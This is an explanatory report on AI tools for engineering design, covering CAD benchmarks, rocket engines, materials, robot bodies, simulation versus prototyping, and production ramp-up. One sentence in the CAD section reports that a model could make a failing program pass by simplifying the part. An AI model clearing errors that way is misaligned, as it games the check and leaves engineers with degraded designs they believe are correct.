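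| 20 kN rocket engines by LEAP 71's software | Test-fired | Engineering rules, performance targets | No direct baseline |
| Crystal by MatterGen | Made and measured | Target stiffness, synthesis | The target |
| Fuel-cell catalyst by CRESt | Tested in a fuel cell | Ingredients, a goal, troubleshooting | Pure palladium |
| Silicone walking robot | Built, and walked | Simulator, a goal, casting | Slower search methods |
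| Jumping robot | Built and tested | A complete robot to modify | The researchers' own version |

### How models write CAD programs

Engineers draw parts with computer-aided design (CAD) software. Early AI tools turned a picture into a 3D surface, which could look right but had unreliable dimensions. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) explains that newer tools instead generate a program with the steps for building the object. For a bracket, the steps might be to draw a rectangle of 100 by 50 mm, thicken it to 5 mm and cut a 6 mm hole near each corner. An engineer who needs bigger holes can change one number and run the program again.

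Models often make mistakes in complicated parts, so they repeatedly run the program, read the error messages, check the result and revise. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026), which used AI agents to generate a large collection of CAD programs, gave its model 19 design principles, including limits on what factories can make. It also told the model to look up the correct command when a program failed, because the model could otherwise remove the error by simplifying the part.

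### Deciding where the material goes

Engineers have used software to shape parts since long before language models. Topology optimisation, which dates from the late 1980s, divides the space a part may occupy into thousands of small cells and gives each one a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A simulation applies the loads, and the software moves material from cells that contribute little stiffness to cells that contribute more. A common rule is:

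cell stiffness = ρ³ × stiffness of the solid material

A half-dense cell uses half as much material as a solid one but has only an eighth of the stiffness. Because partly filled cells provide less stiffness for their material, the software ends up making nearly every cell solid or empty.

People choose the loads, the fixing points and the amount of material. If they forget a load, such as a worker standing on the part, the shape may not bear it. The shapes also tend to have thin, branching struts that are hard to mill or cast, unless engineers set a minimum thickness or specify the directions a cutting tool can come from.

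Language models can do some of this work with very few simulations. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a model that redesigned a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. About 1,650 numbers defined the stent's shape, and the model could run only 15 simulations, so it could not test the numbers one by one. Instead, it gave groups of bends the same shape and corrected individual bends only at the end. This lowered the quantity it was minimising by a third, and a more detailed simulation of the stent opening also showed an improvement. The model calls cost $19.

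The researchers also checked whether the model was using the simulation results or relying only on its training. When they shuffled the results among the bends, it no longer focused its changes on the bends under the most strain, so it must have been using the results.

The model beat conventional optimisers when there were more design parameters to set than simulations to learn from, but a good optimiser caught up when there were fewer. The model's advantage should therefore be largest for products that are slow to simulate, and smaller where surrogate models (fast learned approximations of simulations) speed up trials.

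### What the CAD benchmarks measure

Most CAD benchmarks ask a model to rebuild a part that already exists, then measure how well the two shapes overlap:

overlap score = volume the shapes share / volume they cover together

The first version of *BenchCAD* (2026) contains 17,900 programs for parts from 106 industrial families, about half of them tied to published standards. According to Stevenson's *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (2026), version 2.1 has a core test of 100 cases, which include rebuilding assemblies from engineering drawings and wiring circuit boards. The version 2.0 scores below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026).

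Another benchmark, Parametric CAD Bench, also checks that people can edit the finished file (introduced in hodgesj's *Benchmarks for AI Models and Agents on CAD Tasks*). *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to production equipment because it uses components from 19 categories of factory automation. *A research-grade benchmark for AI CAD agents* (CAD-Bench Lab, 2026) compares AI with human engineers.

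| Benchmark | Who or what took it | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's tools | 0.835 |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 0.754 |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's tools | 0.444 |
| BenchCAD 2.0 | Unreleased OpenAI model | 0.875 |
| BenchCAD 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.594 |
| Parametric CAD Bench | GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex | 0.832 |
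| RealCADBench, single parts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.551 |
| CAD-Bench Lab pilot | Zoo Text-to-CAD | 0.719 |
| CAD-Bench Lab pilot | Four senior engineers | 0.864 |

Scores are comparable only when the version and the tools are the same, so the table can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's best model is ahead. The scores of Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 can be fairly compared, and the jump from 5.1 to 5.2 is very large for successive models.

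The engineers may therefore have already lost their lead. The test dates from May 2026 and covers only 28 tasks. Zoo's tool passed 4% of the tasks at the first attempt. The engineers passed 39%, so the tasks were hard for people too.

RealCADBench also used models older than Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5's programs ran 93% of the time, but the surfaces of its parts had an overlap score of only 0.14. This measure is harsh, since a wall slightly out of place barely overlaps with the correct one. But models typically left out small features and put components in the wrong place, which would still matter in a factory. When GPT-5.5 could run and revise its programs through Codex, its assemblies matched the reference shapes better, but an AI judge comparing them with the original pictures scored them seven points lower.

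A part can get a high overlap score and still be useless. If a model left out the four holes in the bracket described above, the bracket would still score nearly 0.98, but nobody could bolt it to anything. Li and colleagues also rescale each part before measuring the overlap, so the score doesn't penalize a part for being the wrong size. Tolerances affect the score only if they change the exported shape.

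*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tests more of what engineers need. It checks whether a part's design still holds together when its dimensions change, whether a factory could make it, and how its behaviour under load compares with a reference. The eight models tested were much better at editing existing parts than at creating new ones, but complicated edits and load simulations remained difficult. When two parts had to join, the models often found the right area but chose the wrong surfaces.

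The ability to edit existing designs may matter most, because an expanding industry would start from machines that already work. But better machines also need parts that move together correctly. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests whether AI can design such mechanisms. It covers 46 families of mechanisms, and each design must perform the requested motion in simulation.

### Devices that people have built

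Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet in November 2026. From a short request, the model produced the specifications, circuit diagrams, board layouts, built-in software and parts lists. The circuit-board company Diode Computers assembled the devices under the model's direction, and all three worked without changes to their circuits. A little over a year earlier, Claude models could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

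The model also revised its own layouts, moving signals to other pins on the chip when the wiring on the speakerphone's board became too crowded. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69% on an internal test of board layout, compared with 25% for Fable 5. It also notes that the prototypes don't show whether the devices would last or meet commercial standards.

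OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* describes a similar test with GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网科技, two employees spent less than a week using the model to design a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra chose the components and designed the case, circuit board and software, and nobody edited its work directly. A contract manufacturer then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

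If the design took a week and the prototypes a month, making the design instant would save only about a fifth of the total. The device would also need several more rounds of review before production. Astra had not always allowed for tolerances, assembly details or the manufacturer's limits. Yadav (2026) sees the same weakness in robot hardware, arguing in *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics* that AI is very good at generating designs but struggles with motion, variation between parts and manufacturing.

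Rocket engines have gone through much tougher tests. The Dubai company LEAP 71 designs them with software called Noyron. Unlike a language model, Noyron combines physical formulas with engineering rules to turn a performance target, such as thrust, into a shape that a metal printer can make. Its first engine to be fired burned kerosene and produced 5 kilonewtons (kN) of thrust. According to *LEAP 71’s AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, the engine worked on the first attempt and completed a long burn.

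LEAP 71 later tested two methane engines, each with 20 kN of thrust, enough to lift about two tons. One had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle and the other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along a central spike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the engines went from specifications to ignition in less than three weeks. In TCT Magazine, Davies quotes LEAP 71 as saying that Noyron's kerosene engines now work the first time and that its methane engines are close to doing so. The spaceflight company Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a manufacturer had printed a 200 kN Noyron engine, with test firing planned for later in the year.

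These engines are the best evidence so far that software can design demanding hardware that can be built quickly. Noyron avoids some of Astra's mistakes because its rules already cover manufacturing. But rules for rocket engines don't apply to gearboxes or lathes, so engineers would have to write new ones for each kind of machine, or AI would have to learn to. Rocket engines also suit 3D printing because they are complicated and made in small numbers.

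### Materials that exist only on paper

New materials could make robots and factories quicker to copy by replacing rare elements or making tools last longer. AI can propose millions of new materials, but laboratories have made very few of them, and the first claims of new materials were disputed.

GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate, and slower quantum calculations checked the promising ones. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures, of which 381,000 were the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

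A stable crystal may still be useless or impossible to make. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) reviewed the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once.

In the same year as GNoME, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. If a recipe fails, software chooses another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

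Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each metal has its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar metals often share positions at random, and about two-thirds of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials of this kind. The robots mixed and heated powders for 17 days as intended, so the failure was mostly in identifying what they had made.

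Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and removes the disorder step by step, as image generators do with pixels. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked it for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They had one candidate made, and its measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals. But *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) identified the material as a compound that chemists had reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

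In later work, researchers still made far fewer materials than AI proposed. Okabe, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to propose ten million crystals with arrangements of atoms that can produce unusual magnetism. About a million passed a stability check, and the team made two. Proteins are much easier to design and test. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude models designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 chosen targets.

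Automated laboratories have done better at improving a measured property than at finding new crystals. MIT's CRESt system combines language and image models with robots that make and test catalysts. Zhang, Ren and colleagues used it to try more than 900 compositions in about three months (*A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*, 2025). The best contained eight elements and gave a fuel cell 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

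CRESt measured what it was trying to improve, so a mistake in identifying the crystal could not make a failure look like a success. Its goal also included the cost of the catalyst's ingredients, but no other costs, and not the time a factory would need to make the catalyst by the ton.

### Robot bodies and the controllers that move them

A robot's body and its controller have to suit each other. Long legs are useless if the controller has learned to shuffle, so designers can't judge a body until they have trained a controller to move it. The usual method uses two nested loops. The outer loop proposes bodies, the inner loop trains a controller for each one, and the best bodies become the starting point for the next round. If training each controller takes an hour of computing, testing 1,000 bodies takes 1,000 hours. A good body can also test badly if its controller has had too little training.

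*Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a much faster method. The simulator could calculate how a small change to any part of the robot's body would affect the distance it travelled, so the software could improve the whole body at once instead of trying random changes. Starting from a block that could not walk, it produced a walking design in about ten attempts, which took 26 seconds on an ordinary computer.

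The researchers then cast the body in silicone and pumped air in and out to make it walk, at about half its body length per second. The robot was a soft block with legs and had no motors, gears or electronics on board, so the search avoided most of what makes a useful robot expensive and slow to build.

Language models can propose robot bodies. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) describes two systems, RoboMorph and LASeR, in which a model suggests new bodies and the scores from earlier ones guide the search. Models have been less reliable at choosing real components. When asked to select parts for a quadcopter and other machines, one model listed parts that did not exist, gave wrong specifications and included unnecessary parts. In the paper's own method, the language model writes down the physical relationships and limits, which people can check, and conventional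 optimisation chooses the components.

At MIT, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, the same kind of model as MatterGen, to improve a jumping robot. They gave it a complete robot and let it reshape certain parts. It generated 500 shapes, the team kept the 12 that did best in simulation, and they repeated this five times. The printed robot jumped 41% higher than the version the researchers had designed themselves. This is one of the few results that compare an AI design with a human one, although the researchers presumably spent less effort on theirs than a robot company would.

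A robot can also change its body after it has been built. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University made bars that can lengthen, shorten and join at the ends with magnets. *Robot metabolism* shows these bars forming larger robots, which can add spare bars or bars taken from other robots. A pyramid-shaped robot that gained an extra bar as a walking stick moved downhill about two-thirds faster. But people made every bar, including its motors, battery and magnets, so the system had almost no closure.

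### Has AI made production equipment quicker to build?

None of these results shows a machine tool, industrial robot or factory that was built faster because AI designed it. The closest case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running AI models. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI developed it in half the usual time. OpenAI says its models also optimised circuits in the finished chip.

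But faster design doesn't shorten the months an advanced chip spends in the factory, and chips are only a small part of industry's capital. A similar gain in machine tools would shorten the doubling time more.

OpenAI's engineers also use its models for CAD files, manufacturing drawings and simulations in robotics and computing infrastructure. 凤凰网科技 reports that this use, measured by the amount of text processed, has grown 23-fold since February 2026. The growth shows that engineers find the models useful, but it doesn't measure how much sooner any equipment was ready.

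The goals of these projects explain part of the gap. The walking robot's designers wanted distance, the jumping robot's designers wanted height, and GNoME searched for stable materials. Noyron and *Zero-to-CAD* treat manufacturability as a constraint, which rules out parts that can't be made but does not favour parts that are quick to make.

In principle, the same software could search for designs that are quick to copy. For a robot's reducer, it could minimise machine hours while keeping the required torque, backlash and working life. Predicting those hours would be the hard part, since they depend on the factory's machines, its scrap rate and how often tools wear out. Factories could measure the hours for existing parts, but a new process would need trials.

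It is also unclear how much faster very capable AI could make such work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies would be for it to develop. Binder's solar power system is the only public attempt it identifies. A direct test for machinery would be to give a model the design of a working reducer or lathe, ask for a version that takes half the machine time to make, and build both.

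## How much physical testing can simulation replace?

Simulation can already replace most of the prototypes engineers used to build to check whether parts fit, and many of those they used in crash tests. It is much worse at predicting how long a machine will last or whether a factory can make it consistently. So even an AI that could design a machine instantly would have to wait for some physical tests.

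| What a prototype is for | Example | What simulation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors of fit | A pipe runs through a bracket | Find nearly all of them, if the real parts match the design |
| Measuring unknown physics | How a new plastic tears | Little, until someone has measured the plastic |
| Proving durability | A gearbox after a million turns | Find likely weak points, but predict lifetimes poorly |
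| Satisfying regulators | A crash test | Replace the tests for which regulators accept it |
| Testing production | Whether a mould fills properly every time | Find some problems before anyone makes the mould |

### How engineers simulate a machine

The finite-element method divides a part into small pieces, called elements, that are simple enough to calculate. In a crash simulation, the computer works out the forces between neighbouring elements, uses them to calculate each element's acceleration, and moves everything forward by a tiny time step. The step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross an element, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound crosses a 10 mm steel element in about two microseconds, so simulating a 120-millisecond crash takes at least 60,000 steps.

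Simulating finer detail takes much more computing. Halving the size of the elements in a metal sheet requires four times as many elements and twice as many time steps, so the simulation takes eight times as much computing. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), a complex crash simulation can take 30 hours on about 300 processors.

Fluid simulations divide space into cells and calculate how mass and momentum move between them. Turbulence is the main difficulty, because many eddies are far smaller than any practical cell. By a textbook estimate, capturing all of them takes about Re^(9/4) cells, where Re is the Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly a flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity. For a car at 140 km/h, Re is about 7 million, which implies more than 10¹⁵ cells. The detailed car simulations used in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates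 for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) have about 160 million cells each, so an approximate turbulence model has to account for the eddies they can't capture.

Engineers also have to supply numbers that the equations don't contain, such as the load at which a spot weld tears. They measure these on samples, then simulate the same test and adjust the model until its results match the measurements. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP (2025) expects carmakers to calibrate and validate their crash models this way, using tests of materials, components and seats on sleds, before they simulate cases that nobody has tested. Simulation therefore replaces some whole-car tests but still depends on smaller, cheaper ones.

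### Aircraft that fit together on screen

Boeing designed the 777 airliner in the early 1990s without a full-size physical mock-up. Engineers assembled the aircraft on computers and looked for parts that overlapped or that a mechanic couldn't reach. *The Boeing 777* (Glende, 1997), written by the programme's chief engineer for systems, reports that design changes and fit problems fell by 60–90% compared with the older 767. The new tools raised development costs, but Boeing expected to save 15–20% on the whole programme.

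The digital model did not replace physical tests of strength and endurance. Boeing bent the wings of one airframe until they broke, ran engines through 3,000 cycles on the ground and used five aircraft for flight tests. Another airframe went through a simulated flight every four minutes, day and night, to reach three lifetimes' worth of flights. If an airliner makes 40,000 flights in its life, simulating three lifetimes at that rate takes 11 months. Boeing's test was still running in 1997, two years after the first delivery, which was acceptable because the test airframe aged much faster than any aircraft in service.

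Boeing extended digital assembly to its suppliers for the 787. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the system let suppliers check that parts would fit nearly perfectly before shipping them, and that it had already prevented thousands of errors.

A physical test revealed the 787's most serious early structural problem. Half of a wing's main structure had withstood 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Then & Now*. But when Boeing loaded a complete airframe in 2009, layers of composite separated where the wings join the fuselage. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing postponed the first flight, planned for that June, after its analysis showed the aircraft could fly safely only within very narrow limits. The 787 first flew in December, after engineers added fittings at 34 points.

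It isn't clear that a better simulation would have prevented this. Aerospace Testing International reports that Boeing blamed manufacturing, while insiders blamed the design.

Digital assembly also failed to prevent gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage, which Boeing discovered in 2020. Fixing them took three to four months per aircraft, according to AIN (2026). A model of the parts as designed can't reveal manufacturing errors unless engineers also measure the real parts.

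### Fewer crashed cars

Carmakers have gone further in replacing tests. For the 2027 Chevrolet Bolt, GM skipped nearly all crash tests of pre-production cars, running only the final one that regulators required. *How GM Used Virtual Crash Testing To Bring Back the Chevy Bolt* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that this saved about two dozen cars. GM had checked its software against real tests of airbags and seats, and much of the car came from an earlier Bolt. But engineers had substantially changed the front structure, so the simulations had to predict something new.

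BMW once built 130 prototypes for one version of its 3 Series, at $350,000 each, and expected to need a third as many for the next version, according to a WardsAuto article citing the president of a company that sold simulation software. BMW Group says it ran about 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series. Germany's vehicle regulator now accepts some of BMW's simulations as equivalent to physical tests, after outside inspectors audited the method.

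Most of those 90,000 simulations can't have replaced physical crashes, because crashing that many cars at $350,000 each would have cost more than $30 billion. The simulations mainly let engineers try more variations. Volkswagen's head of vehicle safety similarly says in Keysight's *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing* that simulation had saved some prototypes, but the number of crash scenarios had also grown, so engineers were covering more of them with the same amount of testing. Volkswagen aimed to eliminate physical tests during development and keep only those needed before a car went on sale.

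But a carmaker that skips prototypes may get its first physical results only after making the production tools, when changes cost the most. The engineering association NAFEMS (2024) reported that all major carmakers still combined simulation with physical tests.

### Faster answers from surrogate models

A surrogate model learns from earlier simulations instead of solving the equations. In *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning*, Akhare, Nabian and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 frontal crashes of one car body, changing the thickness of 33 parts by up to 20%. Their best surrogate predicted the results of simulations left out of its training, with an error of about 1%.

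That error was measured against other simulations, so any mistake in the original simulator would carry over to the surrogate. The test set was only 5% of the 150 designs, all of which had the same basic shape. Each simulation took more than an hour on a computing cluster, so the surrogate saves time only for engineers who want to compare well over 100 variations.

Once trained, surrogates are much faster than simulations. The one in *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) predicts a crash in 2.6 seconds, about 350 times as fast as the 15-minute simulation. The paper also reports a speedup of up to 20,000 times, but that compares the surrogate's time on a simplified car with the simulation time for a full one. GM (2026) says machine learning and simulation have cut its roof-crush analyses from 8–40 hours to less than five minutes.

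Surrogates do much worse on unfamiliar designs. Nerrise and colleagues tested five surrogates trained to predict the air pressure on one family of saloon cars. Their errors were 4–28% on that family, but at least 58% on other sets of simulations, which included SUVs and simplified car shapes. After further training on ten simulations of the new type, errors fell to 8–49%. But in 23 of 40 comparisons, surrogates trained on those ten simulations alone did better.

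The new simulations also used different software, turbulence models and wind speeds, so the car's shape doesn't explain all of the error. Surrogates should still help more when AI is improving an existing machine than when it is proposing a completely different one.

Engineers can also simulate factories using digital twins, which are computer models they keep matched to a real machine or factory. GM runs equipment virtually before installing it and uses augmented reality to check that it will fit on the factory floor. The company says this saves weeks when starting up a plant, but doesn't say how long a start-up takes.

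### Where predictions fail

Some physical processes are hard to predict because tiny differences have large effects. In a crash, a slightly different shape can make one part slide past another instead of hitting it. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) notes that small changes in shape can greatly change the injuries a simulation predicts. Friction is similarly hard to predict because it depends on roughness, dirt, lubricant and wear, so engineers usually have to measure it.

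Fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, magnifies errors in another way. For many metal parts, the number of loads a part survives is roughly:

lifetime ∝ 1 / stress^m

The exponent m is often between 3 and 10. If m is 5 and the real stress is 10% higher than the simulated one, the part lasts 62% as long as predicted. If m is 10, it lasts 39% as long. Corrosion is even harder to predict, because it can start at a scratch and depends on years of exposure to water and salt.

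Robots can learn to cope with errors in a simulation. Engineers train a controller in thousands of simulated worlds with different friction, weights, motor strengths and delays, so that it learns movements that work in all of them. Real conditions then only have to fall within that range. The robot may move more cautiously than it needs to, but it can also use its sensors to correct its movements. A gear tooth can't adjust if the stress on it is higher than the simulation predicted, so designers have to make it stronger or test it.

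Computer chips show that simulation can miss errors even when the physics is well understood. Designers simulate chips extensively before making them, but Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips got a design right at the first attempt, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several versions. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, found no single cause but pointed to the growing complexity of chips and the software that runs on them.

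Designers can't test everything a chip might do, because just 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking designs takes about half of project time, according to Siemens. Better reasoning could help a lot, because many errors are mistakes in logic that a careful enough designer could find. Finding them before manufacture would also save the months that each extra version spends in the factory.

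### When is it better to build?

Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School studied when engineers should switch from simulation to prototypes. Early designs contain many errors, which engineers can find cheaply by simulation. As the remaining errors get harder to find, a prototype eventually reveals more of them for the same money. In INFORMS's *GET IT WRONG THE FIRST TIME, SAYS HARVARD PROFESSOR* (1998), Thomke reports that some chip designers switched too early, only because they had used up the time set aside for simulation.

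SpaceX is known for building prototypes early and often. Between December 2020 and May 2021, it flew five prototypes of its Starship rocket's upper stage to about 10 km. The first four were destroyed, one of them minutes after landing, and the fifth landed intact. SpaceX uses simulation too, but it could accept losing these prototypes because they were fairly cheap and carried nobody.

In an industrial explosion, AI would make simulation cheaper, but robots would also make physical prototypes cheaper, so engineers might build more prototypes.

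### What remains if design is instant

A 36-month programme to develop a new machine tool might consist of 18 months of design, 12 months of making the moulds, dies and other production tooling, and 6 months of durability tests. If AI made the design instant, the programme would still take 18 months.

| Programme | Months |
|---|---|
| Original | 36 |
| Instant design | 18 |
| Instant design, with durability tests during tooling | 12 |
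| Instant design, but the first version fails its tests and needs new tooling | 36 |

A single late failure could therefore cancel the whole gain. If each version has a probability p of failing, and each failure means repeating the tooling and the tests, the programme takes 18/(1 − p) months on average. That is 36 months if half the versions fail and 20 if a tenth do. Accurate simulation would still save a lot of time after design became instant, by preventing some of these failures.

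Testing machines while the production tooling is still being made would reveal failures sooner. But the test machines would need printed or specially machined parts, which may wear differently from production parts.

A superintelligence would probably learn more from each test. It could fit the machine with sensors, compare their readings with a simulation and work out the cause of a failure from fewer examples. It could also run many tests at once, which is particularly useful for finding rare defects. To have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects one machine in 1,000, engineers need to test about 3,000 machines, and a large robot industry could test them all at the same time.

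Parallel tests help less with slow wear. A thousand gearboxes that each run for a month reveal a lot about the first month of use, but little about the sixth. A superintelligence could measure tiny amounts of wear and extrapolate. That works if wear is steady, but not if it speeds up once a hardened surface has worn through.

Engineers can speed up some of these tests. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C of warming, so a test of how plastic ages might take about three weeks instead of six months if the plastic is 30°C hotter. If the plastic gets too hot, however, it may fail in a way it never would in normal use. Boeing's fatigue test saved time by leaving out the hours of cruising between take-off and landing. A factory robot that already works day and night has fewer idle hours to leave out, so its tests would need heavier loads or faster movements, which could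 also change how it fails.

Regulators sometimes accept a shorter test if it is more demanding. Earlier twin-engine airliners needed two years of service before they could fly routes far from an airport. The 777 qualified by the time it entered service, partly because Boeing had flown one on 1,000 test flights that imitated airline service.

Industry could also start production before the tests finished, as Boeing did with the 777. This would be riskier if industry were growing fast. If it doubled every six months and put a new gearbox in every machine it built, half of all machines would contain that gearbox by the end of a six-month test. Using the old gearbox in some of the new machines would limit the damage from a hidden flaw but also delay the benefits of the better design.

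## How long does it take to get from a working design to volume production?

Complicated products often take between a few months and two years to go from a finished design to production at the planned rate, cost and quality. Manufacturers call this period time-to-volume.

The manufacturer first needs moulds, dies, fixtures and machines. It then checks that suppliers can make good parts consistently, and does small pilot runs to find the steps that go wrong. Production starts slowly and with many defects. During this last stage, called the ramp-up, engineers raise the yield (the share of units that work) until the line reaches its full rate.

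Figure says that ramping up production of its third-generation humanoid required checking parts from hundreds of suppliers and setting up more than 50 inspection points along its lines. Each finished robot goes through over 80 tests, and robots squat, press and jog thousands of times to expose early failures.

Figure says production rose from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. If the factory ran day and night, its output doubled about every 26 days. Steady growth at that pace would have produced about 870 robots in 120 days, but Figure had delivered just over 350, so the hourly rate was probably a recent peak.

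Just over 80% of the robots passed their final tests the first time. Even very reliable steps can produce a yield that low. If a robot goes through 50 steps and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, only 78% of robots come out right. At 99.9% per step, the yield would be 95%.

Suppose a line starts 100 robots a day, spends $10,000 on each, and can't repair the failures. At a 50% yield, it makes 50 good robots a day at $20,000 each. At a 95% yield, it makes 95 a day at about $10,500 each, using the same equipment. *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* calculates that in hard disk drive manufacturing, raising yield by three percentage points can be worth about 6% of revenue. Yield matters most when capacity is short, as it would be throughout an industrial explosion.

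### Selling output or running experiments

Engineers often raise yields by experimenting on the production line, which takes time away from making products. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models how a plant should divide its capacity between experiments and production. Experiments sacrifice the most revenue early on, when prices are high, but early learning is also worth more because the plant benefits from it for longer.

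A plant that can start 100 units a day with a yield of 50% makes 50 good units a day. If it spends a fifth of its time on experiments for three months, it makes 40 a day during that period. If the experiments raise the yield to 80%, it makes 80 a day once they end.

| Plan | Good units in 360 days |
|---|---|
| No experiments | 18,000 |
| Experiments in the first three months | 25,200 |
| The same experiments, starting six months later | 19,800 |

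The early experiments reduce output by 900 units, which the plant recovers in 30 days at the higher yield. They are therefore worthwhile if the product stays in production for more than 120 days. Fast growth makes early output more valuable, because industry can use it to expand, but even if industry doubled every six months, the break-even point would only move to about 129 days.

Terwiesch and Bohn also include the effect of speed on defects. A line that makes 100 units an hour at a 90% yield produces more good units than one that makes 120 at 70%. Running a new line as fast as possible can therefore reduce its output of good units.

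### What held back earlier ramps

Ford built its Willow Run factory to mass-produce B-24 bombers during the Second World War. The factory completed only 56 in 1942, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that the factory made 453 in April 1944, or about one for every hour it was open.

Constant design changes caused much of the delay, because each one required slow, expensive updates to the assembly line. Ford also found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and many contradicted each other. It replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow. AI could presumably have done most of that redrawing very quickly. By the time the Willow Run plant was working well, the military wanted a newer bomber.

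Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the same war, had a more stable design. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined records from Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first ship took 273 days to build, and its fastest, delivered 16 months later, took 31 days.

Economists have often used the Liberty ships as evidence that workers learn from experience. Thompson found other explanations for nearly all of Calship's rise in output per worker. Workers started the first ships before the yard was finished, and the yard later got bigger cranes and more welding equipment. The initially approved funds covered only a third of what was eventually invested in the yard. Quality also fell as workers rushed their welds, and more than a tenth of all Liberty ships developed fractures.

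This weakens the case for using wartime experience curves to forecast an industrial explosion. If the yard built ships faster mainly because it had more cranes, a self-expanding industry would also have to build more cranes to get the same speedup.

Tesla was slow to reach volume production of its Model 3, largely because it installed more automation than it could get to work. Production began in July 2017, and Tesla planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year. It made only about 2,400 in the last quarter, and did not reach 5,000 a week until the end of June 2018. The main obstacle was an automated line for battery modules, which Tesla had to partly redesign while people did some of the work by hand.

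### How quickly is robot production growing?

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots industry made in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
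| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

They consider the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from very small numbers, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Wartime production gives some indication of how much a surge in demand could speed this up. US fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high during the war as before it. If robot production sped up by the same factor, production of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and production of more established types every 10 to 16 months.

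These surges show how fast output of one product can grow when it takes resources from others. The total weight of aircraft made in the US grew 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, doubling every ten months. US manufacturing as a whole only tripled between 1938 and 1943, doubling in just over three years. The slower figure is the better comparison for an industrial explosion, because all of industry would have to expand. However, wartime industry still depended on human workers.

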